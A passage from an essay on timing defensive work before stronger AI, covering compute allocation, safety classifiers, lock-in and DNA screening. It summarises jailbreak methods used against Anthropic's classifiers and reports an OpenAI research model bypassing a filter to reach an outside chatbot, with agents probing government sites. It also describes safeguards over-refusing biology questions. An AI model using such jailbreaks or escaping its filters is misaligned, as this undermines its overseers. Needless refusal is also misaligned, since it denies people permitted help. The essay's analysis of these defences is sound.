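An obvious objection is that stronger AI will write the datasets, tests and specifications too, and there is good evidence for this. Bakšys and colleagues produced useful training data automatically, and ARIA stopped paying for abilities it expected to get for free. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* presents a method for deriving formal specifications from ordinary-language requirements. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* adds that some tasks already have precise specifications and that AI tools can help people write others.

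Even a stronger AI couldn't generate everything it needs. A hospital has to consent to share its scans, and an AI that has never seen them can only guess at their peculiarities. Collecting a year of baseline measurements takes a year. People also have to agree on what they want. A doctor may prefer a damaged scan with a warning to no scan at all, while a security engineer would rather the software refused the file. The hospital has to accept one of these choices itself, though an AI can explain the consequences of each.

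Asking one AI to check another's specification helps only to a limited extent. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can repair real software and prove the repair correct, uses a panel of AI auditors to review its specifications and describes their verdicts as "evidence rather than proof". Several auditors may catch a careless mistake, but they can't detect that a specification omits a particular hospital's need to open scans from a machine discontinued in 1998.

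Both sides are right about different parts of the work, which affects how much preparation is worth doing. Suppose that writing tests and a formal specification takes three of the six months in the opening example, and that stronger AI could do it in a few days. Getting consent and agreement takes the other three months, and stronger AI can't speed that up. A team that does nothing beforehand finishes around month 16 instead of month 19. A team that arranges only the consent and agreement finishes a few days after month 13, almost as early as a team that also spent three months on technical preparation.

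The few cases described here also suggest that it is easier to learn new tools late than to agree late on what software must do. Microsoft's agents could write proofs for SymCrypt because public standards, which cryptographers had spent years settling, already specified what the two algorithms must do. Donaldson began with no experience of Lean and made rapid progress with AI's help. Neither case compares a prepared organisation with an unprepared one, so they can't show how many months preparation saves. But they do weaken the argument for training the charity's maintainers in new tools now, though not the argument for settling what the new reader must do.

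Donaldson warns against relying on AI for deep expertise. He suspects that people who ask it for help whenever they get stuck will learn less in the long run, so that many will know enough to be effective but fewer will understand the subject thoroughly. The charity will need at least one person with that thorough understanding to recognise when a specification is wrong despite being precise and proven. That person could start by working with the volunteers from the 1990s to write down, in plain language, which damaged files the reader must open and why.

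## Competing claims on AI labour when it is most needed

Suppose the charity has prepared well, with a specification, test files and an approved budget. In month 12, an AI company finishes a model that could rewrite the image reader in a week. The charity still needs the company to sell it the work, but the company may have a more profitable use for its chips, or may think the model is too dangerous for outsiders to use.

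### What else the chips could do

An AI company can use its computing power to serve customers, to develop stronger models (capability research) or to make its models safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats these as claims on a single stock of chips, so more for one means less for the others. If the company itself does defensive work for society, that work competes for chips in the same way as safety research. If a charity pays for the work, the charity is an ordinary customer, with no priority over people who want help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

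Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. OpenAI may be moving the other way. Epoch AI's estimates, which Gan cites, put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025.

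This split affects the price the charity pays. A company has little reason to sell an hour of chip time for less than the hour is worth in its own research. Suppose customers pay $3 an hour, and the company's least useful hour of research is also worth $3 to it. If better AI makes that research hour worth $9, the company will move chips from customers to research. Customers will then bid up the price of the remaining chip time, and each extra hour of research will become less useful, until the price equals the value of the least useful research hour, somewhere between $3 and $9.

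More chips would bring the price down, but not quickly. AI companies must book much of their capacity years in advance, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the critical period lasts only twelve months, it could be over before anyone has installed the chips ordered at its start.

The cost of AI labour won't rise as fast as the price of chip time, because better models do more work per hour. If chip time becomes *p* times as expensive and an hour of it does *e* times as much work, a job costs *p*/*e* times what it did before. By the earlier estimates, better algorithms alone cut the cost of a job to about a third each year. If the price of chip time tripled over that year, the charity would pay as much for the job as it would have before waiting.

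Gan infers that Anthropic already values computing power more for research than for the revenue it could earn by selling it. The company took in nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers and says it lacks the computing power to meet demand, yet it uses most of its computing power for other purposes. The inference is plausible, but average revenue doesn't show what one more customer would pay, and chips bought for training may not be suitable for serving customers.

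### How much labour the companies would redirect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will use AI to help make later AI safe. Cotra pointed out in her 80,000 Hours interview that none of them says how much of its AI labour it would use for this. She thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that the companies, under pressure from competitors, don't redirect much of this labour to safety. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could still be more than its human safety staff, but the other 99,900 would mostly be speeding up the development that the 100 were trying to make safe.

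Cotra's 0.1% is an illustration, and the little evidence available suggests a larger share. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, or perhaps 4% of its total computing, which is about forty times Cotra's figure. But the estimate relies on rough labels that staff gave their work, and an ordinary week is weak evidence of what the share would be during a race. The estimate also covers safety research on the company's own systems, rather than defensive work elsewhere, such as repairing hospital scanners.

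In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it excluded any computing power OpenAI secured later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total by 2026.

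Cotra would rather see companies steadily raise the share going to safety as AI improves, because a large company rarely manages a sudden change of direction. She would also like honest reports of how they divide their staff, AI labour and fine-tuning work between safety and capability. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies could agree to spend half their computing power on safety. Cotra thought such a contract would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would need inspectors who could tell what each team was working on, and she thinks governments don't have regulators with that much technical knowledge.

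One difficulty is that good safety research can also make models more capable. Another is that Anthropic plans its computing as one pool rather than by task, so an inspector would have few records to check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for auditors but does not specify how much computing power should go to safety.

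The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something much stricter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the group's example, in which at least 70% of computing power would go to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The charity would benefit as a customer, but the companies would give up most of the research they think they need to stay ahead.

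### A model of how to divide the chips

Gan tries to work out how much computing power safety research should get, when it should get it, and who should go without. The work is a single-author preprint about safety research at one AI company. Its main inputs are Gan's own assumptions and judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so its figures show what follows from one scenario, not the chance of a catastrophe.

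The scenario starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In the reference case, the company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later date by exp(−*S*). In this scenario, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

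Gan then lets safety research take computing power from customers, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. This limit equals about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50% in every row of the table.

| Plan | Customers | Safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 5% | 75% |
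| Constant increase in safety | 35% | 15% | 58% |
| Two stages | 24%, then 45% | 26%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Rises to 45% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

If the reference risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases the total hazard falls by about half. Customers give up the same amount under the last three plans, so the drop in risk from 58% to 51% comes entirely from doing more of the safety work early. By Gan's equations, the early stage of the two-stage plan lasts until around month 12 of the 18, because the plan switches when capability has gone 30% of the way and progress is slow at first.

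The best ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls each month at the rate

2*λ*/*A* + *G* + *q* − 2*r*.

Here *λ* is the present hazard, *A* the hazard still to come, *G* the growth of computing power, *q* the growth in the quality of customer services, and *r* the discount rate. Safety knowledge is worth most at the start, when nearly all the hazard is still to come. A given share of the chips becomes more valuable to customers over time, because the number of chips grows and the models improve. Only the discount rate favours later safety work. With computing power doubling every six months, the ratio falls by at least 10% a month.

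This argument assumes that safety research is no more productive at the end of the period than at the start, which limits how well it applies to building defences. A repaired image reader also protects against everything that comes later, which seems to favour building early, but the main reason to put off defensive work is that AI will get better at it. In Gan's model, the best ratio rises instead if productivity grows faster than *λ*/*A* + *G*/2 + *q*/2 − *r*, which is between 7% and 8% a month at the start of the scenario. The charity has been assuming that AI's speed at its work doubles every four months, which is growth of about 17% a month. At that rate, the best plan in the model would be to hold back at first, so the model gives little support to translating code this year.

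The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, so a company that devotes a constant 5% learns no more per month when it has eight times as many chips. If the part of this learning that needs computing power instead grew with the square root of the amount used, growth in computing power would no longer be a reason to work early.

Gan also considers taking the chips from capability research rather than from customers. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of the scenario by about three days. The choice depends partly on the starting split, and the chips should come from capability research once it uses more than about 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, so Gan recommends that Anthropic slow capability research to make room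 for extra safety work. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

The charity's access to AI labour depends on who gives up the chips. In the two-stage plan, customers lose almost half their computing power for the first year. Unless someone classed the charity's work as safety research, a rule meant to make AI safer would leave the charity with less AI labour just when it wanted to start.

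A company could in principle free far more computing power for safety or defence by postponing capability research. If its computing power quadrupled in a year, it could pause this research for that year and then follow its old schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. This is the wait calculation applied to AI development itself. But the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need only about a year to catch up.

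Fear of being overtaken could keep most of the chips in capability research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies get through the same scenario in 18 months, while a rule binding all three, set in their joint interest, would stretch it to 69 months. Each company gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would use half their chips for research, so the 18 months is an input to the model. The 69 months depends on the same uncertain judgements about risk.

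### When outsiders cannot get the best models

Cotra says an outside group could fail to get enough AI labour either because an AI company charges more than the group can pay or because it refuses to sell at any price. A company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best model for its own research and sell one that is only a little better than theirs. It would lose some profit but keep its methods secret, and its lead might grow.

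Companies also limit access because they fear misuse. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. A charity with an ordinary account would have to work with Astra's safeguards on, and a request to find an exploitable flaw in an image reader looks much the same whether it comes from the maintainer or a thief. The charity should therefore ask now what proof of identity and purpose it would need, since an approval that takes three months would use up most of a four-month lead over attackers.

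Developers may also stop work on a model for safety reasons. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models bypassed a poorly configured filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that this was the company's second pause in three months. According to Reuters, OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although by December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has disclosed that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

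OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. During the break, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. On a very small scale, OpenAI did what Cotra hopes companies will do in a pause, which is to stop improving AI for a while and use the AI they have for defence.

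These interruptions seem to have affected future models more than the ones customers were already using. Exame reports that OpenAI's new restrictions apply to research environments, separate from those its customers use. An 11-day pause is also short compared with the year a hospital may take to install new software. But OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps, so longer pauses are possible, and a team that was ready and waiting for a particular model would lose all that time.

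### Insuring against a shortage

Cotra was thinking mainly of Open Philanthropy, which might want to spend billions of dollars on AI labour in the critical period. She suggests that a funder could protect itself against high prices by owning assets that rise with the price of computing power, such as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or other AI companies. If a fraction *f* of the fund is in such assets, their value is multiplied by *m*, and the price of AI labour is multiplied by *p*, the fund can buy

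(1 − *f* + *fm*)/*p*

times as much AI labour as it could have bought before. The table shows the result as a percentage.

| Share of fund in AI assets | Labour triples in price, assets triple | Labour triples, assets only double | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 200% |
| Half | 67% | 50% | 150% |
| All | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Holding AI shares protects a funder only if the shares rise at the right time. Their price may already reflect the expected boom, and a government that restricted AI development in a crisis could make them fall just as AI labour became scarce. If the shares collapsed, the funder would have to cut its other spending, such as on vaccines and salaries. Owning shares in an AI company also doesn't oblige the company to sell the funder access to its best model.

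Cotra's more extreme suggestion is for the funder to own chips, which it could rent out in ordinary times and take back for defensive work in the critical period. She acknowledges that the funder would still need the latest models to run on them, and so would need a deal with the developers. The developers might be unwilling to let their models leave their own data centres. Chips also lose value as better ones come out, and somebody has to house and power them.

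Without such a deal, the funder could still run open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. These models lag by four to seven months at hacking, which is a serious handicap against a government with its own advanced AI. But a defender that could afford enough chips of its own would have roughly the same tools as criminals who also depend on open models. Owning or reserving chips is therefore fairly good insurance for defensive software, though probably only for a large funder or a group of smaller ones.

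Her last remedy is to spend a growing share of grants on AI labour and to track that share separately. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going to salaries. Suppose a funder spends 2% of its money on AI labour now and wants to spend 50% when the critical period begins. The share has to grow about 1.7-fold a year if that period is six years away, or fivefold a year if it is two years away. A funder that falls behind this schedule learns early that it isn't ready. But spending this way gives the funder practice without guaranteeing it a supply of AI labour, and it may pay today's prices for work that AI could do much more cheaply later.

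The practice could still be valuable, because a funder with plenty of money may be slow to spend it. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and then had to convince two to four layers of managers. Cotra doubts that this process would suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. Wiblin imagined a donor hesitating for months, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra worries most about uneven progress, in which AI becomes excellent at mathematics or manufacturing but remains poor at making grants. The funder's staff would then see little change in their daily work and might not realise it was time to spend.

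A funder could also reserve capacity in advance, as the AI companies do. A contract for a fixed amount of AI labour at a fixed price, with the right to use the newest model on sale, would protect the funder if prices rose. But the funder would still have to pay the agreed price if prices fell, and the contract would not help if the developer did not sell its newest model to anyone.

### Whether competition will keep AI labour on sale

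Cotra expects that people will be able to buy AI labour at the start of the critical period if they can afford it. When she gave the interview, the leading companies seemed to be within about a month of one another, and none had a strong barrier against competitors. A company that refused to sell would lose customers to the others. It would also have to explain the lost profits to its investors, which would be difficult if it wanted to keep its progress secret.

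Anthropic's finances strengthen this argument because they leave the company badly in need of customers. It expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and would have to pay about 80% of that whether it used the capacity or not, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew more slowly in the third, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion.

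Prices so far also suggest that research is not crowding out customers. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did, even though demand exceeds its supply. The company would have had little reason to cut prices if research were already crowding customers out.

But a company can sell a great deal of AI labour and still keep its best model to itself. Anthropic could also do without sales for a while. It holds about $131 billion, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Its cash could cover those deals for about 15 months with no revenue, which is longer than the twelve-month critical period that Cotra fears. In Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and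 it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to put research before customers when the two conflict.

Faster progress also makes any lead more valuable. If AI capability doubles every four months, a company one month ahead has a model 19% more capable than its rival's, and the gap stays at 19% while both keep growing at that rate. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes the company's model twice as capable as its rival's. Cotra gives such accelerating growth as the main reason the market might stop being competitive, and she is very uncertain about what happens after the early part of the critical period.

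The argument that developers will keep selling access is therefore convincing for ordinary models in the next year or so, but much weaker for the newest models once AI research speeds up sharply. A planner can allow for this without knowing the exact odds. In the earlier example of a $100 million defence, with $500 million of damage at stake and a 1% chance of attack each month, waiting seven months was worth about $15 million. If developers then shut the team out for another year, and the price had not fallen by the end of it, the extra delay would add $60 million in expected damage. A 25% chance of this would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

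The charity can tolerate more risk than that, because it needs only a small amount of AI labour and an open model may soon be able to rewrite its image reader. It should test the best open model on a few files every few months. If the results are good enough, the charity could still do the work if Anthropic or OpenAI refused, though less quickly and conveniently.

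## What early deployments teach and what they lock in

The charity can test an open model on a few files to find out whether the model could rewrite its image reader. But to learn what will happen when a hospital tries to install the rewritten reader, the charity has to put an early version into use, even if stronger AI will soon write a better one.

Suppose the charity gives one hospital a partly finished reader in month 3 and learns that the scanner's warranty allows only the manufacturer to change its software. Negotiating new terms takes eight months, until month 11. If stronger AI arrives in month 12 and rewrites the reader in a month, the hospital can install it in month 13. A charity that had skipped the early version would learn about the warranty in month 13 and have new terms in month 21. The early version saves eight months even if the charity discards all of that version's code.

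Early users also report failures that nobody thought to test for, and they learn to work with the new tool. A hospital that has seen one small update go well may accept a larger one sooner. Forethought adds that companies may invest in a kind of tool once somebody has shown its value. But an early version costs money, and its users may get stuck with a design they would rather replace.

### A safeguard that refused too much

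AI companies use classifiers, AI systems that sort text into harmless and harmful, to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with weapons. Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around the safeguards. The most dangerous are universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that checked questions and answers separately. To train it, the researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary English, which they called a constitution, and had a language model produce examples of each.

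The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which was far too much for customers, but it was good enough to test. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it for bounties. None of them got even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but they exposed two problems outside the classifier. A mistake in the surrounding software let users receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged a problem, and the most successful participants mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded answers. A team that tested only the classifier on stored examples would probably have missed both.

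Sharma and colleagues' next version used a smaller model and a much longer list of permitted topics. This version blocked 95% of a set of new attacks, while the chatbot alone refused 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It refused harmless questions about chemistry more often than most other harmless questions.

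*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that further testing had revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. The team therefore built a classifier that judged each answer together with the question, which was more robust but cost 50% more.

To reduce the cost, they had a cheap classifier check everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. If *a* is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

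1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*))),

where *w*·*a* is a weighted sum and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. This takes almost no extra computing. The table compares the four designs, including a rebuilt version of the original one.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
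| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better check | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute overhead is large and fairly certain. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the original design and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. If the last design had been as weak as the original, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. Anthropic also changed the questions and bounties between trials. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design, but outside experts with automated tools had found some for the one before it.

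Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt original in the table.

The cost fell about 43-fold from the second row of the table to the last. A newer small model, with better engineering around it, accounts for about a threefold reduction, and most of the rest came from changing the design. A company that had kept the second design and waited for a better model would have missed most of the saving.

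But a company that had built nothing could have read Anthropic's papers and started with the last design. This is a good reason to let somebody else go first when they face the same problem and will publish what they learn. Waiting for others doesn't help the charity much, because nobody else is likely to investigate its hospitals' warranties.

The developers also learned a lot before customers had to rely on the new system. Paid testers found the attacks, and the team measured the final refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. The charity could similarly run its new reader beside the old one for a month and compare the images from both, while showing doctors only those from the old reader.

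Anthropic repeated the cycle in 2026 with a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), at launch the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

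Because of that early launch, biologists faced weeks of unnecessary refusals, and the model still wouldn't help them with professional research in fields such as virology. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses, so the 85% shows that the safeguard became less of a nuisance but doesn't show that it became safer.

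### What stronger AI can reuse

Sharma and colleagues pointed out that their labelled examples could also train other kinds of safeguards, including linear probes. A year later, researchers continuing their work trained the probe on examples made in the same way, and needed only about a quarter of the examples they had. The probe's weights work with only one model, so Anthropic has to train new weights for each model it protects, but it can reuse the constitution, the examples and the record of past attacks.

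Machine translation changed much more. Google launched its translation service in 2006 with a statistical system that assembled sentences from phrases in existing translations. In 2016 it began to replace this system with a neural network, and years of work on phrase tables and rules for ordering phrases lost most of its value. The new system still learned from existing human translations, and researchers could still judge it with BLEU, a measure of translation quality that an IBM team published in 2002.

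Someone who had waited until 2016 could have used the same texts and the same measure, and would have avoided ten years of engineering. ARIA made a similar judgement when it stopped funding specialised AI, as did the Institute for Progress when it advised against complex scaffolding. The case for waiting is strong where early work mainly gets round a model's present weaknesses, but weaker where people need the tool in the meantime. Millions of people used the statistical translations for ten years, and a defence that worked for that long would still have been useful even if it then became obsolete.

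The charity can often tell whether a lesson will last by repeating a failed task with another company's model. If both models fail to open the same damaged scan, the difficulty is probably in the file or the specification, and the charity should record it. If only one fails, a quick workaround is enough, and the charity should expect to delete it later. The test can mislead, because models trained on similar data may fail in the same way.

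### How an early design becomes permanent

Once hospitals, scanner makers and regulators have adapted to a design, replacing it means changing many arrangements at once. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives a simple model of how a technology gets locked in. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because early users find faults and suppliers fix them. Economists call this increasing returns. Half of the adopters prefer one technology and half the other, and they take turns choosing, in random order.

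Suppose each adopter's favourite of two technologies is worth *u* more to them than the other before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value. An adopter will give up their favourite only if the alternative leads by more than *u*/*r* adopters. Until one technology has that lead, everybody takes their favourite, and the lead rises or falls by one at random. Sooner or later it passes the threshold, and from then on everybody takes the leading technology, so its lead can only grow.

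Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which each adopter's preferred technology is worth 10 to them at first and the alternative 8, and every ten adopters add 1 to a technology's value. A lead of more than 20 adopters outweighs individual preference, and it takes about 440 choices on average for one technology to get that far ahead. If each adopter added twice as much value, it would take only about 120. People therefore have less time to find out whether they have chosen well when a technology gains more from wide use.

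Everybody can also end up with the worse technology. In Puffert's other example, the value of technology A starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each adopter in turn chooses A, since nobody gains by being the first to take B. After 90 adopters A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters.

A funder who knew this in advance could pay people to choose B. Making up the difference for each early adopter would cost 63 in total, in the same units, and after 20 adopters people would choose B without being paid. If the funder waited until 90 people had adopted A, it would have to pay 50 people a total of about 383, roughly six times as much.

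Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get stuck with an inferior technology they could profitably replace. In Puffert's account, they argue that anyone who foresees the better outcome has a reason to bring it about. The owner of the better technology could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. If nobody does this because switching would cost more than it gained, then keeping the existing technology is efficient.

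Much of the dispute has been about the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that it became standard largely because typing schools happened to teach it first, and people kept it despite better designs. Arthur repeated a report that typists were 35% faster on the rival Dvorak layout. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and the ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of at most 2% to 6%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call it a misconception that QWERTY is less efficient.

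Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about the keyboard's quality, but Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument about the typing schools. Railways are a better example of an early choice that lasted. George Stephenson copied the distance between his rails from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have favoured wider track. Railways meet David's three conditions for lock-in, since their parts have to fit together, each line gains from matching its neighbours, and the investment is hard to reverse. Hospital scanners also meet all three.

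The dispute matters less to someone who has yet to choose a design. Even if keeping an old design is efficient once replacing it is expensive, a planner would do better to keep replacement cheap from the start. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy also needs an owner who can profit from the better technology, and nobody stands to profit from a free image reader. Planners also can't foresee much while AI changes every few months. Foresight may not even help, because *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

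The adopters in Arthur's model have to replace their old equipment as soon as it wears out. A hospital can often keep its old software for another year and see which new reader works best. But after a wave of attacks, it and its neighbours would probably install whatever was available. A badly designed defence could therefore become the standard simply because it was ready, which is one more reason to prepare a good one in advance.

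### Screening DNA orders

DNA companies were already checking their customers' orders when new AI tools made it possible to redesign dangerous proteins in ways the screening software might miss. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They ran more than 75,000 computer-generated variants through four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through, according to heise online's *Study*.

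The researchers then worked with the companies to repair the software. GlobalSpec reported that it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 3% would have worked as real proteins.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by dividing the redesigned sequences into short pieces. Two of the four repaired tools still detected them reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before.

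The researchers could make these repairs quickly because the companies already had software and staff to check orders. The tests therefore showed what a real customer would have got past the screening, and suppliers could add the repairs to systems in daily use. If the companies had waited for a better method before screening orders, they would still have no screening. The likely successor would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known ones, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no such system was ready for use.

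A working system can also make governments more willing to act. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening software. Its developers hope it will encourage regulation in countries that have avoided it for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

But those regulations could lock in the present method. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, the frameworks in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU still rely on comparing orders with the sequences of known pathogens. Wittmann and colleagues expect such comparisons to become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes moving gradually to screening by function, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. If the law still required the old method, a company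 that adopted the new one would have to pay for both. The simple add-only list suggested earlier would need the same kind of successor.

### Keeping the lessons and replacing the design

Governments could reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, they could require a company to catch a certain share of test orders by any means it likes. But somebody would have to keep the test orders secret and up to date, and companies might tune their software to the test. Checking results would also be much harder for an inspector than checking whether a company uses an approved list.

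An expiry date also forces people to reconsider a rule. The expiry date should apply only to the required method, so that the duty to screen continues if legislators miss the deadline. In the earlier example of a $500 million attack, six months without a defence cost $30 million in expected damage, so a 10% chance of such a gap costs $3 million. Contracts can expire too, but a supplier with a one-year contract will invest less in the product than one with a five-year contract.

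Keeping the AI model replaceable can be expensive. Anthropic's design with separate classifiers should be easier to move to a new chatbot than the one with a probe, but it uses about eight times as much computing. A company with millions of customers should probably use the probe and retrain it for each model. The charity uses far less AI labour, so it can afford to keep its work independent of any one model. Each replacement also needs fresh testing. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the last design, and the charity couldn't afford that much testing for every new model.

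An open interface is a published description of how one part of a system exchanges data with the rest, which lets anyone build a replacement for that part. Let *q* be the chance that the charity will want to replace the reader, *S* the cost of doing so without such an interface, and *S*′ the cost with one. An interface that costs *I* is worth building if

*I* < *q*(*S* − *S*′).

If the interface costs $20,000 and lowers the cost of replacement from $150,000 to $30,000, it saves money on average as long as the chance of replacement is above one in six. The chance is probably much higher for the reader's code, because AI is improving so fast, but it may be lower for the hospital's scanner, which could be in use for another ten years. An interface can also become locked in, so the charity should test it with at least two different readers before asking manufacturers to adopt it.

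A small first deployment limits how many people come to depend on the early design, but it also limits what the charity learns, because one hospital may have an unusual scanner or an unusually helpful IT department. Three hospitals with different equipment would be a better trial, but support would cost perhaps three times as much. A shadow deployment avoids most of the risk to patients, but it doesn't protect the hospital while the old code is still running, and it can't show whether doctors will trust the new images.

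Lock-in is sometimes useful. Forethought suggests that early work on a safer approach to AI can lead more and more people to adopt it. If every hospital reported failed images in the same format, each new reader would benefit from all the earlier reports, and that format would be worth making permanent. The charity's first agreement with a hospital should therefore specify which files the reader must open and how staff report failures, but not which AI model the charity will use.

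## Software flaws as a test case, 2023 to 2026

People have used AI to find and repair software flaws for long enough to compare early attempts with later ones, which is true of hardly any other defence. In 2023, anyone funding this work faced roughly the same choice as the charity. They could pay for tools built around models that would soon be out of date, or wait for better models. The US government and several companies went ahead, so there is now some evidence of what early work achieves.

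### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves in copies of real programs, including image libraries and medical software, so they knew how many of those the systems missed.

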